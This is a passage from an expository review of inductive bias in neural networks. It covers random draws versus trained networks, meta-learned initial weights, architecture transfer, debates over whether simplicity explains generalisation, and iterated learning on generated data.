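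These experiments used more data than Peleg and Hein's, but their training sets were still small, ranging from 40 points to 2,500 CIFAR images. For handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues used 250 images and a network with 362 weights, or about 1.4 weights per image. Fitting that many images leaves so few weights little freedom to vary, so this experiment is a weak test of heavily overparametrised networks.

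In some cases, random draws have an even clearer advantage, which shows that the optimiser's bias can also be harmful. Grokking is generalisation that sometimes arrives long after a network has fitted its training data, for example in modular arithmetic. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* attributes the delay to gradient-based optimisers, which trap the network in solutions that generalise worse than typical ones, much as cooling a liquid too fast traps it as a glass. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks that had already generalised on modular arithmetic then memorised additional noisy data. Those sampled from the high-entropy region kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, but those trained with AdamW dropped to about 75%.

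### The density of states in binary networks

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the amount of training data could explain why Peleg and Hein's results differed from those of Yang and colleagues. They studied networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible settings. The density of states g(A, Q) is the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. When A equals the size of the training set, the value of Q with the largest g gives the test accuracy of a typical network that fits the training data.

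The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates g with a random walk. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights, which changes the scores from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′), and accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)).

If 1,000 settings share one pair of scores and 10 share another, the walk accepts every proposed move from the common pair to the rare one but only 1 in 100 of those back. With the correct g, it therefore spends equal time on each pair, however rare.

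Since g is unknown, the algorithm starts with an estimate of 1 everywhere. After every step, it multiplies the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, so pairs that the walk visits too often become harder to enter. When the visits are roughly even, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and repeats until f is almost 1. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy. The largest network had about 152,000 weights, and its run on 600 digits took 645 hours.

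The table shows test accuracy in per cent, first for a typical randomly drawn network that fits the data and then for gradient descent on the full training set. Fashion-MNIST consists of pictures of clothing, and both datasets have ten classes.

| Dataset | Network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
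| MNIST | Wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

For the base network on MNIST, the gap falls from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. Every gap is smaller with 600 examples than with 30, but the smallest is still 5.4 points. More data does not always reduce the gap. For the deeper network on MNIST, it grows from 8.3 points with 300 examples to 12.6 with 600, though accuracy varied enough between training runs that this could be chance. With random batches instead of the full dataset, the gap grows between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six cases.

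Percentage points may also overstate the convergence, since two methods that both approach 100% accuracy must end up close together. The typical random base network makes about 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 MNIST examples, and about 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rises for all three networks on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST, so the experiments do not establish that random draws would catch up with more data.

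The amount of data also cannot fully explain the conflicting results. Yang and colleagues found no disadvantage for typical networks with 250 digits, whereas Pakman and colleagues found gaps of 8 to 17 points with 300. Pakman and colleagues' networks had at least 120 weights per training example even in the largest experiments, compared with about 1.4 in Yang and colleagues' digit network. The degree of overparametrisation may matter as much as the amount of data. But greater width did not harm random draws in the binary networks, and it raised their accuracy slightly in five of six comparisons.

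Binary weights limit how far the results apply. In the theorems on wide margins, weights grow during training, but binary weights cannot, and they have no adjustable starting scale. Training the networks also required a special method that stores real-valued weights but uses only their signs in the network, with Adam as the optimiser. Pakman and colleagues present the binary networks as a way to isolate geometric effects, not as models of large-scale training.

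### What would settle the question for large networks

Researchers still lack measurements of the typical test accuracy of large networks with continuous weights that fit thousands of examples. They would need to compare it with the accuracy of well-initialised SGD, and to vary the width and the amount of data separately. If the architecture is mainly responsible for generalisation, the typical network's error rate divided by SGD's should approach 1 as the data grow, even in heavily overparametrised networks. A ratio that stays well above 1, or rises with width, would be evidence that the optimiser is responsible.

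Counting every combination of training and test accuracy is probably too slow at that size. A faster test would take random steps through the space of weights and accept only those that preserve the fit. One walk could start from a network trained by SGD and another from a network chosen to fit the training data but fail on new data. If both settled at the same test accuracy, that would be good evidence of how well a typical network that fits the training data generalises. If their accuracies stayed different, the test would be inconclusive, because either walk might be stuck near its starting point.

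The answer could also depend on the distribution from which the weights are drawn. Uniform weights in a fixed range and Gaussian weights scaled to each layer give different priors, and the theorem on depth needs a further rescaling. Large language models do not fit their pretraining text exactly, so researchers would have to replace an exact fit with a limit on the training loss. A stricter limit might favour different networks.

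## Can initial weights replace architecture?

If initial weights from earlier training could give a fully connected network the biases of a convolutional one, designers could choose an architecture for its computational efficiency and use the initial weights to supply the bias. Researchers have tried this in several ways, with mixed results.

### Innate weights, wiring and timing

Developmental psychologists faced a similar question about what infants are born with. Elman, Bates and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) that people who call a behaviour innate may mean that biology fixes the brain's representations, its architecture or the timing of its development. In *Origins of language* (1999), Elman matched each of these three with features of artificial networks.

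| What is innate | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | Particular connections between neurons | Values of the weights before learning |
| Architecture | Neuron types, layers, pathways between regions | Activation function, learning rule, number and arrangement of layers |
| Timing | Schedule on which cells divide and connections grow or die back | Order in which data arrive, growth of the network, changing learning rates |

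Elman counts the learning rule as architecture, whereas research on implicit bias usually treats the update rule as a separate source.

Elman, Bates and colleagues concluded that innate representations are rarely, if ever, a plausible explanation of higher cognition. When experimenters moved fetal brain tissue from one area of the cortex to another, it developed properties suited to the signals it received there. Elman also argues that the genome holds far too little information to specify every connection. By one estimate, describing an adult human body takes about 5 × 10²⁸ bits, while the genome holds about 10⁹.

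The capacity argument does not apply to artificial networks, because a programmer can copy billions of starting weights exactly. Good starting weights may also only make a behaviour quick to learn. Such weights do not count as innate knowledge for Elman, Bates and colleagues, who reserve that term for connections that already support a behaviour.

### Learning where to start

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, searches for such weights. For each of many tasks, it copies the current starting weights θ, trains the copy on a few examples and measures its loss on other examples of the same task. With a single training step, the copy's weights are

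θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ),

where α is the step size. MAML then discards the copy and adjusts θ to lower L_test(θ′), the loss after learning. The starting weights themselves may perform badly on every task, as long as a step or two from them leads somewhere good.

Suppose the linear model of the running example faces many tasks whose true weights are (3, b), where b varies between tasks and averages zero. No starting point does better on average than (3, 0). The example x = (1, 2), y = 5 comes from the task with b = 1, so the right answer for the new input (2, 1) is 7. Gradient descent predicts 7.6 when starting from (3, 0) and 4 when starting from zero.

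Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-SGD*, extended MAML to learn part of the update rule as well. As *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) explains, Meta-SGD replaces the single step size with a learned step size for every weight:

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ),

where α is now a list of numbers and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Unequal step sizes change the direction of the step as well as its length. At (3, 0), the gradient in the example is (−2, −4). Step sizes of 0 and 0.25 move the weights to (3, 1), which is exactly right, and the same two numbers give the right answer in one step for every value of b.

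Starting weights can set w₁ to its usual value of 3, but only the step sizes can encode that it never needs to change. A step size of zero freezes the weight, which turns a preference for that value into the kind of restriction that designers normally build into an architecture. Meta-SGD learns both the starting weights and the step sizes, so an experiment that uses it tests the starting weights and the update rule together.

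### Learning a language from 100 examples

In *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020) used MAML, so their networks differed only in their starting weights. They invented languages that convert an input word into an output word divided into syllables. Four preferences govern the conversion: syllables should start with a consonant, syllables should not end with a consonant, no sounds should be added, and no sounds should be deleted. Languages rank these preferences differently, so "kep" may stay "kep", lose its last consonant to become "ke", or gain a vowel to become "ke.pa". Each language also has its own small set of consonants and vowels.

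The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Meta-training used 20,000 languages, with 100 examples of each for learning and another 100 for testing. After 100 examples of a new language, the network converted 98.8% of unseen words without a mistake, compared with 6.5% for the same LSTM with random starting weights. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias in Neural Networks*, estimate that the randomly initialised LSTM needs roughly 20,000 examples. The saving applies only to learning each new language, because meta-training itself used 4 million examples (200 for each of the 20,000 languages).

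McCoy and colleagues then checked which biases the starting weights contained. They reversed one or both of the preferences about consonants, so that a language might favour syllables that end in a consonant. The meta-trained network needed 5.6 times as many examples to learn these languages as the original kind, compared with 1.2 times for the randomly initialised network. The meta-trained network could still learn them, so its bias was a preference rather than a restriction. It also did well on consonants and vowels that were missing from a language's training examples, because those sounds had played the same roles in other languages. But its accuracy fell to 59% when test words were one sound longer than any in meta-training.

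McCoy and Griffiths (2023) later gave an LSTM a more abstract bias in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They meta-trained it on formal languages, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, drawn from a distribution that favours languages with short definitions. On 56 languages held out of meta-training, the network learned from nearly as few examples as a symbolic program built around a similar prior. An LSTM with random initial weights needed about ten times as many examples as the symbolic program.

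The method worked less well for transformers. McCoy and Griffiths think this is because transformers are worse at representing some of the patterns in these languages. If so, the architecture limits which biases the starting weights can carry. Ordinary pre-training, which trains a network to do well on earlier data rather than to learn quickly from new data, was a poor substitute for meta-learning.

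The benefit of meta-training shrank when the networks had plenty of data. McCoy and Griffiths trained a meta-trained network and an ordinary one on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children. Their perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, was 19.67 for the meta-trained network and 19.75 for the ordinary one. For a much smaller network trained on one thirty-second of the text, the figures were 51.2 and 57.4. The meta-trained network also handled deeply nested phrases better on most tests, which fits the repeated patterns in the formal languages used in its meta-training.

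### Four architectures and three kinds of task

These experiments compare starting weights within one architecture. Bencomo and colleagues instead asked whether meta-learning could give different architectures the same bias. They meta-trained 430 networks on three kinds of task, using fully connected, convolutional, LSTM and transformer architectures. For each architecture, they tried 16 combinations of depth and width, kept the one that performed best on held-out tasks, and repeated the process with ten random seeds. The meta-trained networks took one training step on each new task. For comparison, they also trained the same networks from random weights for up to 200 steps with AdamW.

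The concept-learning task builds on *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024). The network has to infer a rule such as "small and red" from a few labelled objects, drawn from a set of 16 that differ in colour, shape, size and pattern. It receives each object either as a picture or as a string of four bits. With five examples, the randomly initialised networks reached accuracies of 0.64 to 0.73, depending on the architecture and input format, and the meta-trained ones reached 0.82 to 0.86. With 15 examples, the difference between the best and worst combinations of architecture and input format was about 5 percentage points from random weights and 1 point after meta-learning.

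Many rules can fit the same five examples, so even an ideal learner that knew how common each rule was would make mistakes. The similar scores suggest that all four architectures came fairly close to this ideal. However, the new rules came from the same distribution as those in meta-training, which is the easiest case for the method.

The second task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each network had to distinguish between 20 characters, taken from alphabets not used in meta-training, after seeing five examples of each. The table shows accuracy in per cent; guessing gives 5%.

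| Architecture | Random weights, 200 steps | Meta-trained on all training alphabets | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| Convolutional | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |

The transformer trailed the convolutional network by 62 points before meta-learning and by 5 after it. Meta-learning also lifted the fully connected network slightly above a convolutional network that started from random weights. But the LSTM improved so little that the gap between the worst and best architectures widened from 65 points to 69. The convolutional network also depended least on varied meta-training. When meta-training used only ancient alphabets, it lost 5 points and the transformer lost 34.

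In the third task, a network had to learn from noisy examples to give the remainder when a number between 0 and 99 is divided by m. Bencomo and colleagues first meta-trained networks on odd values of m and tested them on even ones. With 20 examples, the meta-trained networks had a mean squared error between 0.9 and 2.5, compared with 5 to 35 for randomly initialised networks after ten steps. The randomly initialised networks overfitted when trained for longer.

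They then meta-trained on values of m up to 20 and tested on values from 21 to 40. Every architecture failed, and did worse than it had from random weights. Even with 100 examples, the meta-trained networks had errors of 52 to 113, compared with 22 to 49 for the randomly initialised ones after ten steps. Always predicting the average remainder would give an error of about 80. Among the meta-trained networks, the LSTM that read its inputs as bits had the lowest error on familiar values of m and the highest on the larger ones. When trained from random weights, it had the lowest error of any network on the larger values. Plots of a similar LSTM, which read images, show it fitting curves that resembled those of smaller divisors, although the examples clearly indicated a different curve.

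Bencomo and colleagues conclude that an architecture's constraints are weak compared with the biases that starting weights can provide. Their results support this for tasks close to those in meta-training, except for the LSTM on Omniglot. But they used Meta-SGD and did not repeat the experiments with ordinary step sizes, so the learned update rule may explain part of the effect. Architectures that did well from random weights also tended to do better after meta-learning, which suggests that starting weights cannot fully replace architecture.

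### Borrowing from an untrained network

Meta-learning needs many related tasks. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) instead tried to take a bias directly from another architecture. They trained a target network on its task while also rewarding it for resembling a guide network, layer by layer. They measured resemblance with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares which inputs in a batch the two networks represent as similar. A guide with random weights has learned nothing, so any benefit from it must come from how its architecture transforms the inputs.

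An answer on ImageNet counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses, which happens 0.5% of the time by chance. A fully connected network with 50 layers scored 1.7% without a guide, 13.1% with an untrained ResNet-18 as its guide, and 7.5% with a trained one. A wide fully connected network with three layers rose from 34.1% to 39.5% with the untrained guide and to 43.0% with the trained one. The guided networks still scored far below a trained ResNet-18, which reaches 89.2%.

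Untrained guides did not always help. A deep convolutional network without skip connections reached 70.0% accuracy unguided, 68.2% with an untrained ResNet-50 as its guide, and 78.9% with a trained guide. A transformer learning the parity function also improved only with a trained guide.

The guide was normally used throughout training, so it was an extra term in the loss rather than a set of starting weights. In one test, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues removed it after 150 steps, and the 50-layer network still did not overfit in the way it had without a guide. This suggests that good starting weights for such networks exist, though nobody knows how to specify them.

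Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026), in *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, aligned the upper half of a network's layers with those of a deeper, untrained guide network, then discarded the guide and trained the network normally. At most, alignment raised ImageNet accuracy by about four percentage points and lowered the perplexity of small language models by about four points. A ResNet-18 improved from 68.2% to 71.7% on ImageNet after alignment with an untrained ResNet-152. A trained ResNet-152 reaches 77.1%, so alignment closed about 40% of the gap. For the smallest vision transformer, it closed only about 12% of the gap to the largest.

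The controls make it unlikely that alignment helps only by adding computation. Aligning a network with another of the same architecture usually changed little. Aligning it with a shallower one had little effect or made it slightly worse: a ResNet-50 fell from 74.4% to 73.2% after alignment with a ResNet-10. Alignment on random noise instead of photographs or text also produced gains, so early exposure to the data cannot explain them. Properties other than depth also mattered, since an untrained guide that repeated one ResNet-18 block until it was as deep as a ResNet-50 helped less than an actual ResNet-50.

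Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung explain how alignment could affect training by working out the first step. Let each row of the matrix H hold the last hidden layer's features for one example, and let V be the output weights, so that the outputs are F = HV. Suppose V starts at zero. The gradient for the earlier layers is multiplied by V, so the first step changes only V. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, V becomes −ηHᵀG and the outputs become

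F₁ = −ηHHᵀG = −ηKG.

The matrix K = HHᵀ measures how similar the features of each pair of examples are, and in this setting it is the neural tangent kernel. If the kernels of the aligned network and its guide differ by at most ε in spectral norm, their outputs after one step differ by at most ηε‖G‖. The aligned network therefore begins to learn much as the deeper network would have.

This argument covers only the start of training. It also assumes that the two kernels match in size, whereas CKA compares only their shape. During training, aligned networks stayed closer to their guides than ordinary networks did, so the effect outlasts the first step. It is still unexplained why the kernel of an untrained deep network should lead to better accuracy after 100 passes through the data.

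### Fully connected networks and convolution

Setting some of a fully connected network's weights to zero and others equal to one another makes it convolutional. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) converted partly trained convolutional networks to this fully connected form, then continued training with all the weights free to change. By their measure, the connections that a convolutional network lacks never made up more than 8% of the weights, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. The earlier they converted a network, the further it moved from the convolutional pattern.

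An architecture can enforce a pattern in the weights throughout training, but a pattern that is only in the initial weights is preserved best when training has little left to change. In the running example, x = (1, 2) and y = 5. If the architecture forces w₁ and w₂ to be equal, as convolution does with its shared weights, the only solution is (5/3, 5/3). A linear model that merely starts with equal weights, at (1, 1), ends at (1.4, 1.8). If it starts at (1.6, 1.6), where it already nearly fits the example, it ends at (1.64, 1.68).

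Fully connected networks thus have good convolutional solutions and tend to stay near them, but training from random weights does not normally reach them. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) notes that these networks do not develop convolutional structure by themselves when they learn to classify images. It also presents a supervised task on which the structure does emerge, and traces this to statistical patterns in the inputs that involve more than two pixels at a time. A network needs a lot of data to detect these patterns.

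A different update rule can bring a fully connected network closer to convolution without special starting weights. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) first measured which part of convolution matters most. After long training on CIFAR-10, a network with one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers reached 87.1% accuracy. Letting the weights differ between positions in the image lowered this only to 85.9%, while connecting every unit to every pixel lowered it to 78.6%. Most of the advantage therefore came from connecting each unit only to nearby pixels.

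Neyshabur then trained the fully connected version with a rule called β-LASSO, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step and sets the smallest ones to zero. Accuracy rose to 85.2%, and the units in the first layer kept connections mainly to small neighbourhoods of pixels. The rule contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, and shuffling the pixels in the same way in every image does not change the result, so the neighbourhoods must have come from the data. However, the bias towards few connections came from an explicit penalty whose strength Neyshabur tuned for each dataset. The fully connected network also began with 256 million weights, whereas a deeper convolutional network reached 89.8% with 1.45 million.

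## Does a preference for simple functions explain good generalisation?

Researchers who disagree about what selects the solution often give the same reason why it generalises well: it is simple. Those who credit the optimiser usually mean that its weights are small or its margin wide. Those who credit the architecture tend to mean that it has a short description, and work on small starting weights emphasises low rank and few non-zero weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues find one argument behind most of these accounts:

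1. Among the solutions that fit the training data, training prefers those with a certain property, such as a small norm.
2. That property is a kind of simplicity.
3. Simple solutions generalise well.

Most research on implicit bias concerns which functions training tends to produce. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the inference from simplicity to good generalisation. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes this inference look safer than it is.

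### The missing theorem

Classical learning theory links generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of functions rather than of a single function. Its guarantee that training error will be close to true error gets stronger as the capacity of the class falls, and it holds for any data distribution. This is a reason to choose a simple class even without assuming that the world is simple.

The guarantee can hold even if the individual functions are complicated. A class of ten extremely complicated functions has low capacity. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their capacity is infinite, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points that they can separate into two groups in every possible way.

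The newer explanations concern a single function picked from a class with enormous capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that ties the simplicity of one function to generalisation. Without such a theorem, they argue, calling the function "simple" makes a substantive assumption look like an application of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation. Without the word "simple", the assumption might read "functions with a small norm generalise well", which sounds like a claim about particular kinds of data, for which one would want evidence.

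### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No-free-lunch theorems show that no preference among functions that fit the data is good for every problem. Take functions of seven binary inputs again, with the outputs known for 64 of the 128 input combinations. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill in the rest, and for any one unseen combination, half of them give the output 1. Every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over all these possibilities, is therefore 50%, whether it prefers simple functions, prefers complicated ones or guesses at random. Preferring simple functions helps only if simple targets are more common than they would be if every function were equally likely.

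Classical theory also requires an assumption about which functions are right, since every function in a low-capacity class may be poor. But it requires this only to explain why the true error is low, and its guarantee that training error will be close to true error holds without it. A network that can fit anything has zero training error in any case, so the gap between its training error and its true error is equal to its true error. The assumption is then needed to explain the small gap as well as the low error.

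### Bounds that weight functions by a prior

Wilson replies that bounds based on a prior over functions already supply such a theorem. Give each function h on a list a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with weights that sum to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where R(h) is its true error rate, R̂(h) its error rate on the training data and n the number of examples. If shorter descriptions get more weight, a function that takes C bits to store has ln(1/P(h)) of about 0.69C. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a function that fits the data perfectly and takes 10,000 bits has an error of at most about 26%. Random labels in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to record, and for a function that long the bound exceeds 100%. So this bound, like the one Valle Pérez and colleagues used, can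 distinguish real labels from scrambled ones. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% that Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022 for a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10.

This theorem is about individual functions, so it looks like a direct counterexample. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that it gives a useful bound only if some function with a high prior weight happens to fit the data, which is again an assumption about the problem. Their answer can be taken further, because the theorem holds for any prior. Since the weights sum to at most 1, no more than 1,024 functions can have a weight of 1/1,024 or higher, and each gets at least the guarantee for that weight, however convoluted the function. The bound works because few functions have high weights, much as in the classical theory.

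The reply is still useful because, after training, anyone can measure a network's training error and compressed size and obtain a guarantee about its error on new examples, assuming only that they come from the same distribution. This explains why a particular network generalises, given that it turned out to be compressible. It doesn't explain why a compressible network could fit the labels of 50,000 photographs, which depends on the photographs and their labels.

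### Does the preference match natural data?

Wilson argues that natural data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks are biased towards it too. No-free-lunch theorems average over all possible datasets equally, but nearly all of those look like noise, and nobody needs to learn them. As evidence that the networks' bias suits many kinds of data, Wilson points out that transformers have replaced specialised designs in many fields, and that a language model trained only to continue text can forecast time series about as well as some models built for the purpose.

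This view requires an assumption about the world, but the assumption is explicit and has some support. The argument risks being circular, because the simplicity of the world cannot explain the success of neural networks if that success is the main evidence that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss two narrower alternatives. People may collect and sort data in ways that leave simple patterns for a machine to find, or particular kinds of data may have a structure that networks exploit. For images, they cite Batterman and Woodward (2025), who point to correlations among many pixels and to statistics that follow power laws. The second alternative seems more promising, because researchers can measure such statistics without training a network, but the relevant structure might have little to do with simplicity.

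Wilson also argues that a soft preference makes the assumption less risky. His example is a polynomial of order 15 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, so that it uses x⁹ only if lower powers are not enough. On three problems of different complexity, it did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of order 15, at every size of training set. In the bound, halving a function's prior weight adds at most one bit to its description length. A model with a mistaken preference therefore needs some extra data but can still learn the right function, which a mistaken restriction can rule out.

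That is a good reason to prefer soft biases to hard ones, but not to prefer simple functions. A penalty that favoured the highest powers would be just as soft, and it would lead to a wild curve through points that lie on a straight line. As long as several functions still fit the data, the preference determines which one is chosen.

### Measures of simplicity disagree

Even if simple solutions did generalise well, one would have to know which solutions are simple, and that depends on the measure. Among the fits in the running example, (1, 2) has the smallest length, (0, 2.5) the smallest sum of absolute weights, and (5/3, 5/3) the smallest maximum weight. For the new input (2, 1), they predict 4, 2.5 and 5 respectively.

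The lowest-norm and lowest-rank solutions can differ much more. If the bottom-right entry of Razin and Cohen's 2 × 2 matrix is 0.01, filling the missing entry with 100 gives rank 1 and a Frobenius norm of about 100, while filling it with 0 gives rank 2 and a norm of 1.41. Both fit the known entries exactly. Training may tend towards the lower rank, as *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) suggests, but the low-rank answer isn't necessarily the right one.

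Frequency and description length can also conflict. For binary inputs, the counterpart of frequency is sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time. Suppose the training data are 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs to the ten-bit parity function, half of them with each output. Parity fits these data and can be written in one line of code, but its sensitivity is 10, the highest possible. Another function memorises the 200 training outputs and gives one constant output for all other inputs. Its sensitivity is only about 2, but specifying it takes roughly 470 bits. A learner that prefers low frequencies would therefore choose this function over parity, even though parity has a much shorter description.

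Description length also depends on the language of the description, a problem that Sterkenburg and colleagues emphasise. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes any function's description length by at most a fixed amount, but for functions with short descriptions that amount may exceed the differences one wants to measure.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists half a dozen rival definitions of simplicity from the literature, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary and how easily one can read a feature from an untrained network. Paren expects them to agree closely except on specially constructed functions. That may be true of most real tasks, and parity is certainly a special case. However, even a single measure of complexity can fail to predict accuracy. Teney and colleagues found that, on photographs of house numbers, networks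 with different activation functions reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity.

### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which a simple and a complicated feature both predict the label. In one, each image joins a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs zeros with cars, and the other pairs ones with trucks. Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy but relied only on the digits. Randomly swapping the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged, although a network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

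Such a network fails as soon as the digit stops matching the label, but the training data arguably gave it no reason to use the photograph. In a second experiment, the more complex features predicted the label better than the simple one. A single threshold on one input coordinate gave the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other coordinates gave it every time, but only to a network that could separate seven alternating bands. Fully connected networks reached about 95% test accuracy, which fell to 50% when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple coordinate. When trained without that coordinate, the same networks learned the bands and reached 100%. The preference for simple functions therefore lowered accuracy even when the training and test data came from the same distribution.

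The networks also classified between 98% and nearly 100% of their training examples correctly, so they must have memorised most of the cases where the simple coordinate was misleading. A threshold plus a list of exceptions may well take longer to describe than seven bands. The networks preferred a simple feature, but the whole function they learned was not necessarily simple.

The networks also did not find the widest margin, which would require combining all the features. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, where the weights on a simple feature quickly become far larger than those on an equally reliable three-band feature. Their theorem covers only a few early steps, so it does not contradict the margin theorems, which describe training that continues indefinitely.

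Later work has found ways to weaken the effect. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks can learn to use the photographs in the joined images if the method treats the top-ranked spectral components as the most important features. Teney and colleagues' redesigned activation functions shifted networks only partly towards the photographs, and long training still led them to rely mainly on the digits. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes how ordinary training can sometimes correct a network's reliance on a shortcut. Once the network fits the examples that follow the shortcut, they contribute little to the gradient, so the few that contradict it gain influence.

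A preference for simple functions can be unsuitable even where no shortcut exists. On 16 tabular datasets, such as electricity price records, Teney and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees. Activation functions tuned to each dataset closed the gap, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. On image classification, tuning brought almost no improvement over the ReLU. Teney and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers arrived at current designs by trial and error, largely on image tasks. If so, networks suit natural data partly because researchers kept the designs that worked on the data they had.

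Noisy inputs cause a different problem. Suppose the correct output is 1 only when three binary inputs are all 1, and each recorded input has a 25% chance of being wrong. When the record shows three 1s, the chance that all three are correct is 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction from noisy records is therefore always 0, which is simpler than the true rule and wrong for one in eight clean inputs. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data with this kind of noise. The transformers learned parity and majority rules that depended on a few inputs, but typically failed to learn random rules that depended on equally few, even when their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible. In the three-input example, any learner that maximised accuracy on the noisy data would fail. The preference for simple functions matters when the true rule and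 a simpler one fit the noisy data about equally well. LSTMs have a weaker preference for simple functions but failed too, so weakening the preference is not enough to solve the problem.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict when a network will switch from a simple feature to a better one. They assume that the network minimises L + ND, where L is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the number of extra bits needed per example because the rule's predictions are imperfect. If a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs half an extra bit per example, and the correct rule takes 1,100 bits and needs no extra bits, the correct rule has the lower total once there are more than 2,000 examples.

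Experiments on handwritten digits tested predictions of when networks switch from one feature to another as training data increases. In one set, the digits had a colour that was easy to use but unreliable. In the other, each digit had one of many small watermarks, which predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but only in conditions like those in training. With more data, the networks switched from colour to shape in the first case and from shape to watermark in the second. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

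This predicts what networks learn impressively well, but it offers little support for the claim that simple solutions generalise. Marty and colleagues measure a rule's description length by how much data the same kind of network needs to learn it, so a "simple" rule is one that such a network learns easily. They conclude that the preference for simple rules neither promotes nor prevents generalisation by itself. With small training sets, the preference kept their networks from relying on the watermarks but led them to rely on the colours.

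## What repeated training on generated data converges to

A bias that hardly matters in one round of training can matter a great deal when each model trains on the outputs of the one before. In the running example, gradient descent from zero on x = (1, 2), y = 5 gives weights (1, 2), and this model predicts 4 for the input (2, 1). A second model that starts from zero and trains only on that prediction ends at (1.6, 0.8), which gives 4 for (2, 1) but only 3.2 for (1, 2). A third model that starts from zero and trains only on this 3.2 ends at (0.64, 1.28). Every model fits its data perfectly and nothing in the data is random, yet the weight vector gets 20% shorter in each generation and the chain approaches zero. If every model starts from (3, 0) instead, the chain approaches (3, 0).

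This happens because one example fixes the weights in only one direction, and in the other direction each new model keeps its initial value. A model that trained on its predecessor's predictions for both inputs would recover the predecessor's weights exactly. A model that started from its predecessor's weights would keep them, since it would already fit the data.

Cognitive scientists call such a chain iterated learning and have long used it to study how languages change as people learn them from one another. Machine learning researchers worry about model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity that can occur when generative models train repeatedly on generated data. One of the two main accounts of where such chains go is that they drift because every finite sample misses some of the rare cases. The other is that they drift towards whatever the learner is already biased towards, as in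 the example.

### Convergence to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved the main result behind the second account. Their learners all have the same prior P(h), a probability for each hypothesis h before seeing any data. Each learner sees data d and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior,

P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h)/P(d).

Each learner draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and uses it to generate data for the next learner. After many generations, the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

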